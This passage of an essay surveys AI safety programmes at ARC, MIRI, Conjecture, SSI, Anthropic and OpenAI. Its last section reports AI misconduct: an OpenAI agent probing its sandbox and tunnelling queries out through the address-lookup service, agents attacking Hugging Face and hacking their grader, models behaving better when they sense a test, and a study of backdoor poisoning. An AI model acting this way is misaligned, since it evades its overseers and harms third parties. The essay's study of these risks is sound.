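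He groups most current research into work on how training shapes a model's behaviour, work on preventing harmful actions, and work on detecting misalignment. All of it could fail at around the same time. Highly capable models might learn to seek reward and avoid getting caught, however developers adjusted the training. People might then be unable to recognise a harmful action even when another AI pointed it out. Detection would reveal the problem but not fix it, and Christiano expects any pause in response would probably last months or years rather than decades. It would also be chaotic, with the best researchers busy with emergencies. He therefore wants to do some of the thinking in advance. He thinks his 2016 description of the kind of AI he expected fits the systems of 2026 well, so researchers need not wait to see what superhuman AI looks like.

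A critic replied that existing methods do not keep even today's models aligned, so it makes little sense to ask whether they will keep working. Christiano answered with his definition of "breaking down". He added that in the other 70–80% of cases, adequate methods would exist, but an AI could still take over because companies applied them badly. He called this possibility one of the main arguments against working on something like ARC, since a technical researcher could reasonably choose to reduce that risk instead.

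He gives ARC about a 10% chance of meeting its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks networks very likely have good explanations, but sees a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. Including smaller benefits, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. These are guesses by the person who runs ARC, but they are not inflated. Matolcsi, who reported that ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance, would put it much lower.

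A 10% chance can justify a programme of ARC's size if the benefit is large enough, particularly if failure becomes clear early. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a good chance its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. A mechanistic estimate that beats sampling on a fully trained network, even a very small one, would be a useful sign of progress. ARC is hiring someone to automate more of its research with AI, which may speed up the mathematics.

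Christiano planned to make this research his main focus for six months, but he has other duties. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that in September he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. According to the Foundation, he also remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. In November the newest research post on ARC's site was still Winer's overview, which had appeared by June.

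## MIRI and Conjecture: from technical research to calling for a halt

ARC's researchers do not yet know whether their approach will work, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concluded in 2020 that its own most ambitious research had largely failed. Its leaders now campaign for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. Connor Leahy, who led the London company Conjecture, has also moved from research to campaigning. Both groups had hoped to replace the frontier labs' methods with ones that people could understand from the start. The lesson for the other slower programmes depends on whether these two ran out of time or chose the wrong problems.

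### An agent inside its own world

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. From 2013 its main research was agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason, make decisions and pursue a goal.

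An abstract in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* justifies starting early on the grounds that theoretical work could make aligned systems easier to design later. Nate Soares, who signed MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) as its executive director, stressed that the solutions were not meant to be blueprints. He wanted to remove confusion about basic ideas such as "optimisation", so that later developers could at least state the problem correctly. He cited a story by Yudkowsky in which people try to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's laws, and better engines would not help them much.

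Standard theories of decision-making place the agent outside the world it acts on. This suits a chess program, which is not itself on the board and affects it only by moving pieces, but not an AI that manages the data centre where it runs. A complete model of the data centre would have to include the AI's own computer and the model stored in it, so the AI has to work with a simplified model. Its actions might also change the computer it runs on. MIRI calls this situation embedded agency.

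One of the field's standard puzzles, the five-and-ten problem, shows how an agent can go wrong when it reasons about itself. A program may take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it is supposed to get as much money as possible. It knows its own code. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would bring more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

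S: if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, and the program did not take the $10. So if S is provable, S is true, and the program's own system of logic can prove this. Löb's theorem (1955) states that a system able to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

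Every step is valid, but the program would have done better without reasoning about its own choice. The problem is that it uses logic's "if" to evaluate an action it will not take. A chess program can safely consider a bad move because nothing in its model of the board determines which move it will make. But an agent that can deduce its own choice from its code can prove that its other options are impossible, and in logic anything follows from an impossibility.

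No commercial AI chooses by searching for such proofs, and language models don't work this way. The puzzle interested MIRI because a natural definition of a good decision gave an absurd answer in a trivial case, even with unlimited time to think, which suggested that nobody yet had the right definition.

MIRI made some progress on related problems. Ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so it can't express the sensible view that the billionth decimal digit of pi has a one-in-ten chance of being a 7. MIRI's 2016 paper "Logical Induction" showed how a reasoner could in principle assign such probabilities and improve them over time. ARC makes a similar judgement when it treats a fixed hash function as random. Soares acknowledged that machine-learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction, but he valued it because a few years earlier nobody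 could write down any theory of the subject.

### Research behind closed doors

In 2017 MIRI began a more practical line of work alongside agent foundations. It wanted to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights in training. The new method would have to be as widely applicable, but transparent and easier to align.

Soares explained the motive by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but it produced brains with goals of their own, so people now enjoy ice cream and use birth control. He feared that heavy training could similarly produce a system whose goals differed from the ones it was trained for. He thought that making existing systems more robust would not solve this, because they would still be too opaque.

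The researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. MIRI didn't expect this software to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or cost, and Soares warned that it would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He published almost no further detail about the work. From 2018, MIRI kept most new results private unless somebody made a case for releasing them.

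One reason was the danger of helping others to build more capable AI. Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so if a quantity lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety idea of this kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new idea about alignment would resemble.

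He also reported that researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought in case an insight turned out to be dangerous, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings. Writing for outsiders took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit from half-formed ideas. MIRI expected secrecy to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to reduce collaboration with, and criticism from, other scientists.

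In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, he announced that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They stopped partly because the research was moving too slowly. Soares thought alignment researchers had to succeed before AI became as capable as people, and that a project too slow to meet that deadline should give way to one with a better chance.

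MIRI had no such project ready. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million on all its activities in 2020 and ended the year looking for a new plan. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments.

Work on agent foundations continued. That year Scott Garrabrant had published Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework in which the line between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true state of the world may not be among the possibilities one can consider, as when an AI can't hold a full model of its own data centre.

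### MIRI's case for stopping

The search for a better technical plan failed. By late 2021 Yudkowsky saw no way out "through hard work alone". In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, ahead of research, and Bourgon explained the change in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*.

He argues that MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about technical work, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AI would match people across a wide range of tasks, and their median estimate was nine years away. He argues that the leaders had also become less pessimistic about politics. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended,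 the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it away from reckless or malicious users. If governments won't agree to that yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him.

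The halt is meant to be temporary, since Bourgon would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares think people should stop trying to solve alignment for now. They would rather first find ways to make people smarter, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people. This would mean a much longer delay than under any other slower programme.

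In September 2025 the two men made their case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence built with anything like present methods. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can choose what a superintelligent one would want, and that it would have no reason to keep people alive. The 2018 comparison with evolution is again central, but they now propose a worldwide ban instead of a new kind of training.

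### Conjecture's human-sized steps

Leahy founded Conjecture in 2022 with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had released large language models for anyone to use. Unlike MIRI, Conjecture was a venture-backed company. It tried several lines of research before settling on cognitive emulation, which it announced in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023).

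Conjecture wanted AI that is good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess", though it did not plan to simulate a brain. Developers would write down the steps a competent person takes to do a task, then build a component for each step. A component could be ordinary code or a neural network, as long as it did only its own job. The company called any computation that works without anyone understanding how "Magic". It accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and record where they used it.

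Suppose a company wants a system to check invoices. One component reads the supplier's name and the amount from a scanned page, which requires a neural network because invoices vary so much. Ordinary code then finds the matching order and compares the two amounts. If they differ, a third component drafts a query for an employee to approve. If the system queries the wrong invoice, someone can check the record to find the step that failed. A general-purpose agent might do the job faster, but its developers could not list everything else it was able to do.

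Conjecture wanted to keep the whole system within roughly human limits because laws, companies and professions all assume that the people in them have such limits. As a test, it proposed that replacing the people in any arrangement with emulations should not greatly change how the arrangement behaves. The company hoped to use bounded systems to speed up the research that a full solution to alignment requires, but didn't present them as that solution. Careful people would have to supervise the systems, and careless or malicious people could still do harm with them.

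Conjecture called this a slower path. In a footnote, it compared its approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that needed extensive specialised human work, and ordinary AI to AlphaZero, which is simpler in some ways and much stronger. Conjecture was thus acknowledging that its approach had a high alignment tax. The company also withheld most technical details because it thought other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could.

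Leahy's claims became bolder the following year. In *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024), he wrote that most of what Conjecture had tried had not worked, but that it was now "all in" on cognitive emulation. He said the components of a cognitive emulation system could perform their small steps with perfect accuracy, so a system that could do a task once could do it any number of times.

Much depends on the word "perfect". If each component succeeds 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps only 37%. Leahy gave no test results, and neither did the 2023 proposal or Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023). The introduction described the method as the only AI architecture the company knew of that limits what a system can do.

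Even perfect components would not establish that limit. Every computer program is made of instructions about as simple as adding two numbers, which doesn't usefully limit what programs can do. An emulation's safety would depend on how its parts fit together, how fast they ran and how many copies there were. A million copies of a human-like reasoner, each working a thousand times faster than a person, would not affect the world as a human does. Conjecture could have tested the central claim by listing what a finished system was unable to do and paying outsiders to try to make it do those things.

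Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, recognised the problem of combining parts. Their example was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing short programs that later programs could reuse. They admired the fact that people could read each program. But Voyager's library began with sensible entries for making a chest or mining coal, and soon contained one named "mineFiveCoalOresV2". They proposed that people review such programs before, during and after each run, and that developers measure the complexity of the whole system, but they had yet to show that this would keep a large system understandable.

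### From a safety method to a product

Leahy thought safety would help sales. He wrote in February 2024 that businesses want software that carries out instructions exactly, even if it writes worse poetry than GPT-4. Conjecture then had 20 staff and was working with its first corporate customers. If he was right, the company's alignment tax would be negative in its chosen market.

By December the emphasis had changed, and Leahy and Alfour put cognitive emulation last in a five-phase plan. The first phase was Tactics, an online platform that handled chores such as managing databases and logins for programmers running AI applications. Conjecture had also written a programming language for combining calls to language models, and its founders described the language as an early proof of concept. That month Conjecture published articles showing users how to build a text-based game and a copy of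 the web game Infinite Craft.

These tools were useful but far from a bounded system that could speed up alignment research. Tactics also let programmers choose among other companies' language models, so the most capable component in many applications would be the kind of opaque network Conjecture had set out to avoid.

Leahy and Alfour also proposed replacing those networks with an "empty" language model, which would learn the patterns of language and reasoning without learning facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time, check what the model inferred from each, and undo any addition that had unwanted effects. Conjecture could not afford to train such a model, so it worked on adjusting existing ones instead. The founders reported significant progress on this but gave no measurements.

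The company seems to have lasted about another year. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, an online summary of Leahy's interviews and writings, reports that he announced in 2026 that Conjecture had ended after changing its product the year before. It attributes the change to limited funding and commercial competition, citing a retrospective by Leahy. The page for Modern CTO Podcast's *Episode 960* also says that he led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence.

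It had probably become harder for Conjecture to compete. The improvement in general-purpose models that led ARIA to change its plans may also have drawn customers away from a small company selling reliability. Cognitive emulation never had a public trial that could show whether it worked.

Leahy supported a halt before the company failed. In 2023, while he was still running Conjecture, he told members of Britain's House of Lords that governments should limit the computing power used to train a model and make developers liable for harm. He now argues that no government could reliably regain control once superintelligence existed, so prevention has to come first. He also thinks technology has advanced faster than the institutions that should govern it, and that technical work alone cannot close the gap.

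### Too little time, or the wrong problems

A halt would help technical research only if researchers used the extra time well. Soares gave three explanations for MIRI's failure. One of them, the difficulty of the subject, supports the case for more time, but another, a flaw in the theory, does not, because ten more years on a mistaken approach would have achieved little.

MIRI's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge which explanation is right. In 2018 Soares conceded that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations. His confidence that year and his disappointment in 2020 both rested on the judgement of a small group. ARC's theory may be no closer to practical use, but its researchers publish their algorithms and test results, so other people can see where ARC fails if it does.

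MIRI's leaders reply that their case for a halt doesn't depend on whether their own research was sound. In their 2020 statement, they also remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals. Bourgon later added that the field mostly worked on topics unrelated to the central difficulties, or assumed those difficulties away. On this view, everyone should stop because nobody has an adequate method.

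That reply is consistent, but the disagreement is then about how likely current methods are to fail. MIRI's leaders consider failure very likely, while Christiano puts the chance at 20–30%. A failed attempt to replace gradient descent is little evidence for either estimate, since it shows only that one group could not find an alternative in about three years.

Some people close to MIRI objected to the new priorities. According to a note attached to the 2024 update, one staff member supported a short campaign for regulation, but thought that MIRI was better at research and should produce technical work that regulators could use, such as ways to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. A commenter predicted that MIRI would have little political influence and would succeed only in discouraging people from technical research. Bourgon answers that technical research will probably not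 produce results in time unless policy first slows the field. MIRI still planned to fund some research, including alignment work.

Work on agent foundations has also continued since MIRI stopped making it central to its plans. The rule that Bengio's proposed system would use to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts appeared in 2026, as did Heitzig's alternative. Both concern a reasoner that is part of the world it describes. This suggests that at least some of the problems MIRI chose were real, though it doesn't show that solving them is the best way to make AI safe. People can also value this research without opposing a halt. Soares still had some hope for the theory behind the 2017 work when he gave it up as too slow.

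Cognitive emulation gave other researchers less to build on, because Conjecture kept most of the technical details to itself. When the company announced the plan, a commenter on the version of *Cognitive Emulation* posted to the forum LessWrong complained that it was disconnected from all other safety research and would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. The commenter preferred Conjecture's earlier studies of how neural networks work, which other groups could use. Another commenter replied that since hardly anyone knows how to align AI, a proposal that is very different and not obviously bad deserves credit. That was a fair reason to try the idea in 2023.

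## Safe Superintelligence: a company that put off products

Conjecture had to look for customers before it had shown that its method worked. The founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) hoped to avoid that problem by selling nothing until they had built a safe AI that is smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced the company in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024).

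### Giving up revenue but not speed

On its website, Safe Superintelligence promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and a business model that keeps its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The company also plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead."

Any frontier lab could make the first half of that last promise. Sutskever thinks that having no products helps a small company keep up. He made this argument in November 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, is the main public source on SSI's thinking. He said that other companies use much of their computing power to run models for customers, and much of their researchers' time on product features, so what remains for research is closer to SSI's budget than the headline figures suggest. Patel objected that OpenAI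 reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, the $3 billion that SSI had raised by then would have lasted six or seven months.

Sutskever replied that the larger companies divide their computing among many more projects, and that researchers rarely need the largest computer to show that a new idea works. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he co-created in 2012, needed two graphics processors. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed in 2017 in experiments that used no more than 64. He conceded that more computing helps a company that wants to build the best system.

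SSI's promise to keep safety ahead of capability could slow it down. Suppose its researchers found a way to double a model's ability but couldn't tell whether the new model would behave as intended. They would have to stop and find out. But the founders have not explained how they measure safety or capability, or who would decide when safety had fallen behind. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether SSI has ever delayed anything for this reason.

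Having no products is also weak evidence of caution by itself, because many young companies haven't finished making one. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 new AI research companies founded over two years, and that fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial.

### Learning like a person

Sutskever thinks the central technical problem is generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. A model may do brilliantly on a hard programming test, but then fix a bug by introducing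 a second one, and fix the second by bringing back the first.

This may be partly because developers design training exercises with the published tests in mind, which raises scores more than general ability. But Sutskever thinks there is also a deeper difference between how people and machines learn. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, with no one scoring each manoeuvre. Evolution could explain some of this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and coordination for millions of years. It cannot easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming from so few examples, because those skills are recent. He concludes that people must have a better general method of learning, and that machines could have one too.

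One ingredient might be a better value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it receives a score at the end. Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve as a value function in people. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Still, he thinks value functions would only make training more efficient. He has ideas about the more basic problem of generalisation but declined to discuss them.

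He calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies improved models mainly by adding data and computing power, and expects a return to an age of research. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). A year later, the frontier labs were still releasing more capable models, which fits his clarification better than the stronger reading that existing methods were about to stall. Whatever those models lack could still affect how reliably they behave.

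Sutskever connects generalisation to safety in the same way. He suggested to Patel that alignment is difficult partly because a model's grasp of human values is fragile, as is its ability to act on them. Both could be cases of poor generalisation. If a model learned honesty from a few hundred examples as thoroughly as a good employee does, its developers would worry less about situations they had forgotten to include. SSI's work on capability would then also be work on safety, with little or no alignment tax.

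This is a reasonable hope, but better learning doesn't determine a system's goals. People generalise very well, and some use that ability to deceive others in new situations. A model that understood human values perfectly could still pursue something else. Sutskever acknowledges part of this difficulty when he says that he can't explain how evolution made people care about their social standing. A gene could plausibly connect a pleasant smell to a reward, but no sensor detects social standing, so the brain has to work it out from many clues. He considered and rejected the idea that evolution makes people care about whatever activates a fixed place in the brain, because some children have had half their brain surgically removed and their brain regions all moved to the other half.

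Sutskever would like the first very powerful systems to care about sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel. He thinks this may be easier to achieve than care for humans alone because the AI would be sentient too, and people seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves. Patel pointed out that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so such a system could give humans very little weight. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best. He also wanted some limit on the power of the strongest systems, but did not know how to impose it.

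SSI has published no safety method, test or result that would show whether its approach works. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in August 2026 that the company had released no research in two years (*Ilya新模型要来了*).

### Second thoughts about the straight shot

The founders called SSI a "straight-shot" lab because it would go directly to superintelligence. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he thought superintelligence might take a long time, and he now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He said people would understand powerful AI better by seeing it work than by reading any number of essays about it.

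He also predicted that once AI felt powerful, companies would become much more careful and fierce competitors would start to cooperate on safety. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 fits the prediction. It also weakens his reason for SSI to release early, since the frontier labs were already showing the public and each other what powerful AI can do.

Patel gave a different reason for early release, which was that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, found failures and corrected them. He couldn't think of another field in which engineers had made a product safe mainly by thinking about it beforehand. This is a strong objection to a company that develops its system in private. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the plans differ only in what is released first.

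He imagines releasing a very fast learner rather than a finished expert. He compares it to a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. This kind of learning after release is called continual learning. It makes gradual release more useful, because some problems can only appear once the model is at work. It also makes safety tests less informative, because the model keeps changing after it is tested. For example, a copy that was honest when it left the laboratory might learn in a sales department that customers buy more when it conceals a defect.

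Patel suggested that the copies might pool what they learn. If one model did every job in the economy and combined the lessons, it could become superintelligent without anyone improving its design, so a gradual release might not stay gradual. Sutskever expected competition to produce many specialised systems instead, since a company that had spent heavily on learning litigation would be hard to catch up with. Patel answered that a single company could train a copy for each profession. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would go differently. A safety plan needs a better answer than an intuition, particularly if the company's first product will learn from its users.

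### A larger computer and a missing model

In 2025, while SSI was raising money, Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever refused, but Gross, who was then chief executive, left for Meta. Some people took his departure as a sign that SSI had no breakthrough. Sutskever told Patel that Gross had gained a lot of ready cash from the move, and that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta. Sutskever became chief executive and now leads the company with Levy. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about independence, but it also shows how much the plan depends on one person's decisions.

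On July 27, 2026, SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia (2026) announced a long-term partnership that would increase SSI's computing power roughly tenfold. Nvidia also invested in the company. SSI had previously relied on Google's chips, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Sutskever said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". He had earlier told Patel that small experiments can prove an idea and that large computers help to build the best system. His new statement is consistent with that view and suggests that SSI was moving from proving ideas to building the system. Neither company gave a release date or described a safety result that had justified the move.

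In early August, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. On August 26, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* still predicted a release within days. It also reported an unattributed estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If so, SSI had given up customers but still faced commercial pressure from investors.

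The other reports from that week were rumours. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in SSI, wrote that he had received access to the year's most important new model, but did not name its maker. The commentator Andrew Curran repeated what he called unverified talk of a breakthrough in continual learning at a lab outside the leading group, as 凤凰网 reported. A Toronto researcher praised the apparently unlimited memory of a model from an unnamed company. People combined these hints into a story that SSI had built a model whose weights change as it reads, whereas today's models normally keep a new document in temporary memory and lose it when the conversation ends.

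Sutskever's interest in continual learning makes the story plausible, but it would also have made it easy to invent. The unnamed experts in Globes thought such a model should be safer. The Hebrew version of the article, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, explains that earlier attempts to make models learn during use had caused them to lose information or their safety restraints, and that SSI was believed to have solved this problem. Nobody offered evidence that it had, and the English article expresses doubt that SSI had built a safer model.

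August passed, and SSI does not seem to have released a model by early December. In October, Singh still described the company by its stated aim. SSI may have missed the date because it was keeping its promise to wait until safety was ahead, or because the model wasn't good enough, or Baker may have been wrong. The model Baker expected was probably not the promised superintelligence, since less than a year earlier Sutskever had estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away. Releasing anything less would mean abandoning the original straight shot for the incremental approach Sutskever had begun to favour.

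### Privacy without inspection

SSI guards its work closely. In 2025 it had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning the company on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Sutskever had told associates only that he had found a "different mountain to climb".

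There is a safety argument for this. If better generalisation makes AI much more powerful, publishing the method would give it to every competitor, including careless ones. MIRI kept its results private for a similar reason. Researchers who have no launch date can also abandon a bad idea without explaining the delay to customers, and have less reason to train a model for the tests that customers look at. Sutskever thinks even a successful release would show other companies that a different approach was possible. But secrecy protects a commercial advantage just as well, and he told Patel only that "circumstances" made his ideas hard to discuss.

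As with MIRI, the drawback is that outsiders can't find the mistakes. SSI asks for trust in its founders' judgement, and Sutskever's account of research makes this worrying. He told Patel that a strong belief about how AI should work sustains him when experiments contradict him, because the fault may be a bug rather than the idea. That persistence has served him well as an inventor, but someone else should examine the experiments behind a claim that a system is safe.

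SSI could allow this without publishing its training method. It has already given Nvidia what the announcement of their partnership called "rare access" to its guarded research, before Nvidia agreed to the deal. Nvidia was judging an investment in a company that will use its chips, so its approval is weak evidence of safety, but the access shows that confidential inspection is possible. An independent laboratory could test a model under the same conditions and publish only whether the model met a standard set in advance.

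Some of SSI's less secretive competitors have begun to accept outside checks. On September 29, 2026, leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) lists executives at the White House from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and Elon Musk's companies, but none from SSI. OpenAI has also announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. These arrangements are new and may prove weak, but SSI has announced nothing comparable.

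## Anthropic and OpenAI: safety research inside the race

Safe Superintelligence stayed out of the market so that its researchers could work without launch dates. Anthropic's founders, several of whom had led the work on GPT-3, also left OpenAI, but they chose instead to build and sell frontier models and study the safety of those models. They think researchers who leave the frontier miss the most important problems and lose their influence over everyone else. If that is right, the slower programmes are studying the wrong systems, and their caution mainly helps less cautious competitors.

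### The argument for staying

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to work with large, advanced models. In experimental science, researchers rarely get far without close contact with what they study, and the most serious dangers of AI may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, so it must be able to understand them. Researchers also need to know how each method's results change as models grow. And if very large models prove dangerous, only evidence from such models is likely to convince the rest of the world.

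The second part of the argument is that a leading company can influence its competitors, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top" in his November 2026 essay. Competitors can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its responsible practices because those practices attract good staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

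The third part of the argument is that many companies and several governments can build powerful AI, so if a careful company stops, others can still build it and would lead instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or puts it in the hands of authoritarian states.

Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 statement that this strategy carries a risk, since safety research on large models may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. It also considered a pessimistic case in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic's job would then be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm, so that governments could prevent anyone from building it. Working at the frontier would help Anthropic gather that evidence. But Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic case might look like an optimistic one until very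 powerful systems exist. The evidence could therefore appear only when those systems are already a danger.

### Findings that needed a frontier model

Recent research gives considerable support to the first part of the argument. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user or deliberately doing badly on a test (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). They trained o3, then among the most capable reasoning models, to recall and think through written rules against such behaviour before it acted. On 26 sets of tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

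Part of that improvement was misleading. After training, the model more often noted in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher than 0.4%. Researchers could not have found this problem by studying a model too weak to recognise a test.

An accident at OpenAI produced a more worrying result on September 20, 2026. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, using a stored copy of the web without live internet access. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark, downloaded the benchmark from the stored copy and looked for the answer there. That failed too, so it began to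 test its network restrictions.

OpenAI's filter blocked the agent's direct request to a public chatbot, but the agent noticed that the service that translates website names into network addresses could still reach the outside world, and it sent the chatbot questions through that service. After the first attempts failed, it raised its waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds and received the answer "The capital of France is Paris". It then sent 18 more questions, 14 with clues from the task and 4 asking how to get wider access to the web.

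OpenAI said its training had already penalised this behaviour correctly. The agent had learned to solve problems persistently better than it had learned the limits. Only a model with a good knowledge of networks could have found the gap, which neither its designers nor their tests had found. Amodei draws a similar lesson from an incident earlier in the summer, when a group of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

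These incidents also show a drawback of the method. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic promised that researchers would deliberately train dangerous traits only into models too weak to do serious harm. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody had trained the trait deliberately, and the people whose systems the agents attacked had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

Other useful findings did not require a frontier model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers at Anthropic, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and added harmful documents to the training text. About 250 documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the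 smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to poison. The researchers needed models of several sizes to see the pattern, but all of them were small by the standards of 2025. Experiments on small models can't establish whether 250 documents would also be enough to poison a frontier model.

Some safety research needs frontier models, but not every safety-minded group has to build one. Apollo Research, which trains no frontier models, needed OpenAI to give it access and carry out the extra training. A frontier lab can refuse such access, which is a good reason for rules that require it but a weaker reason to found another frontier lab.

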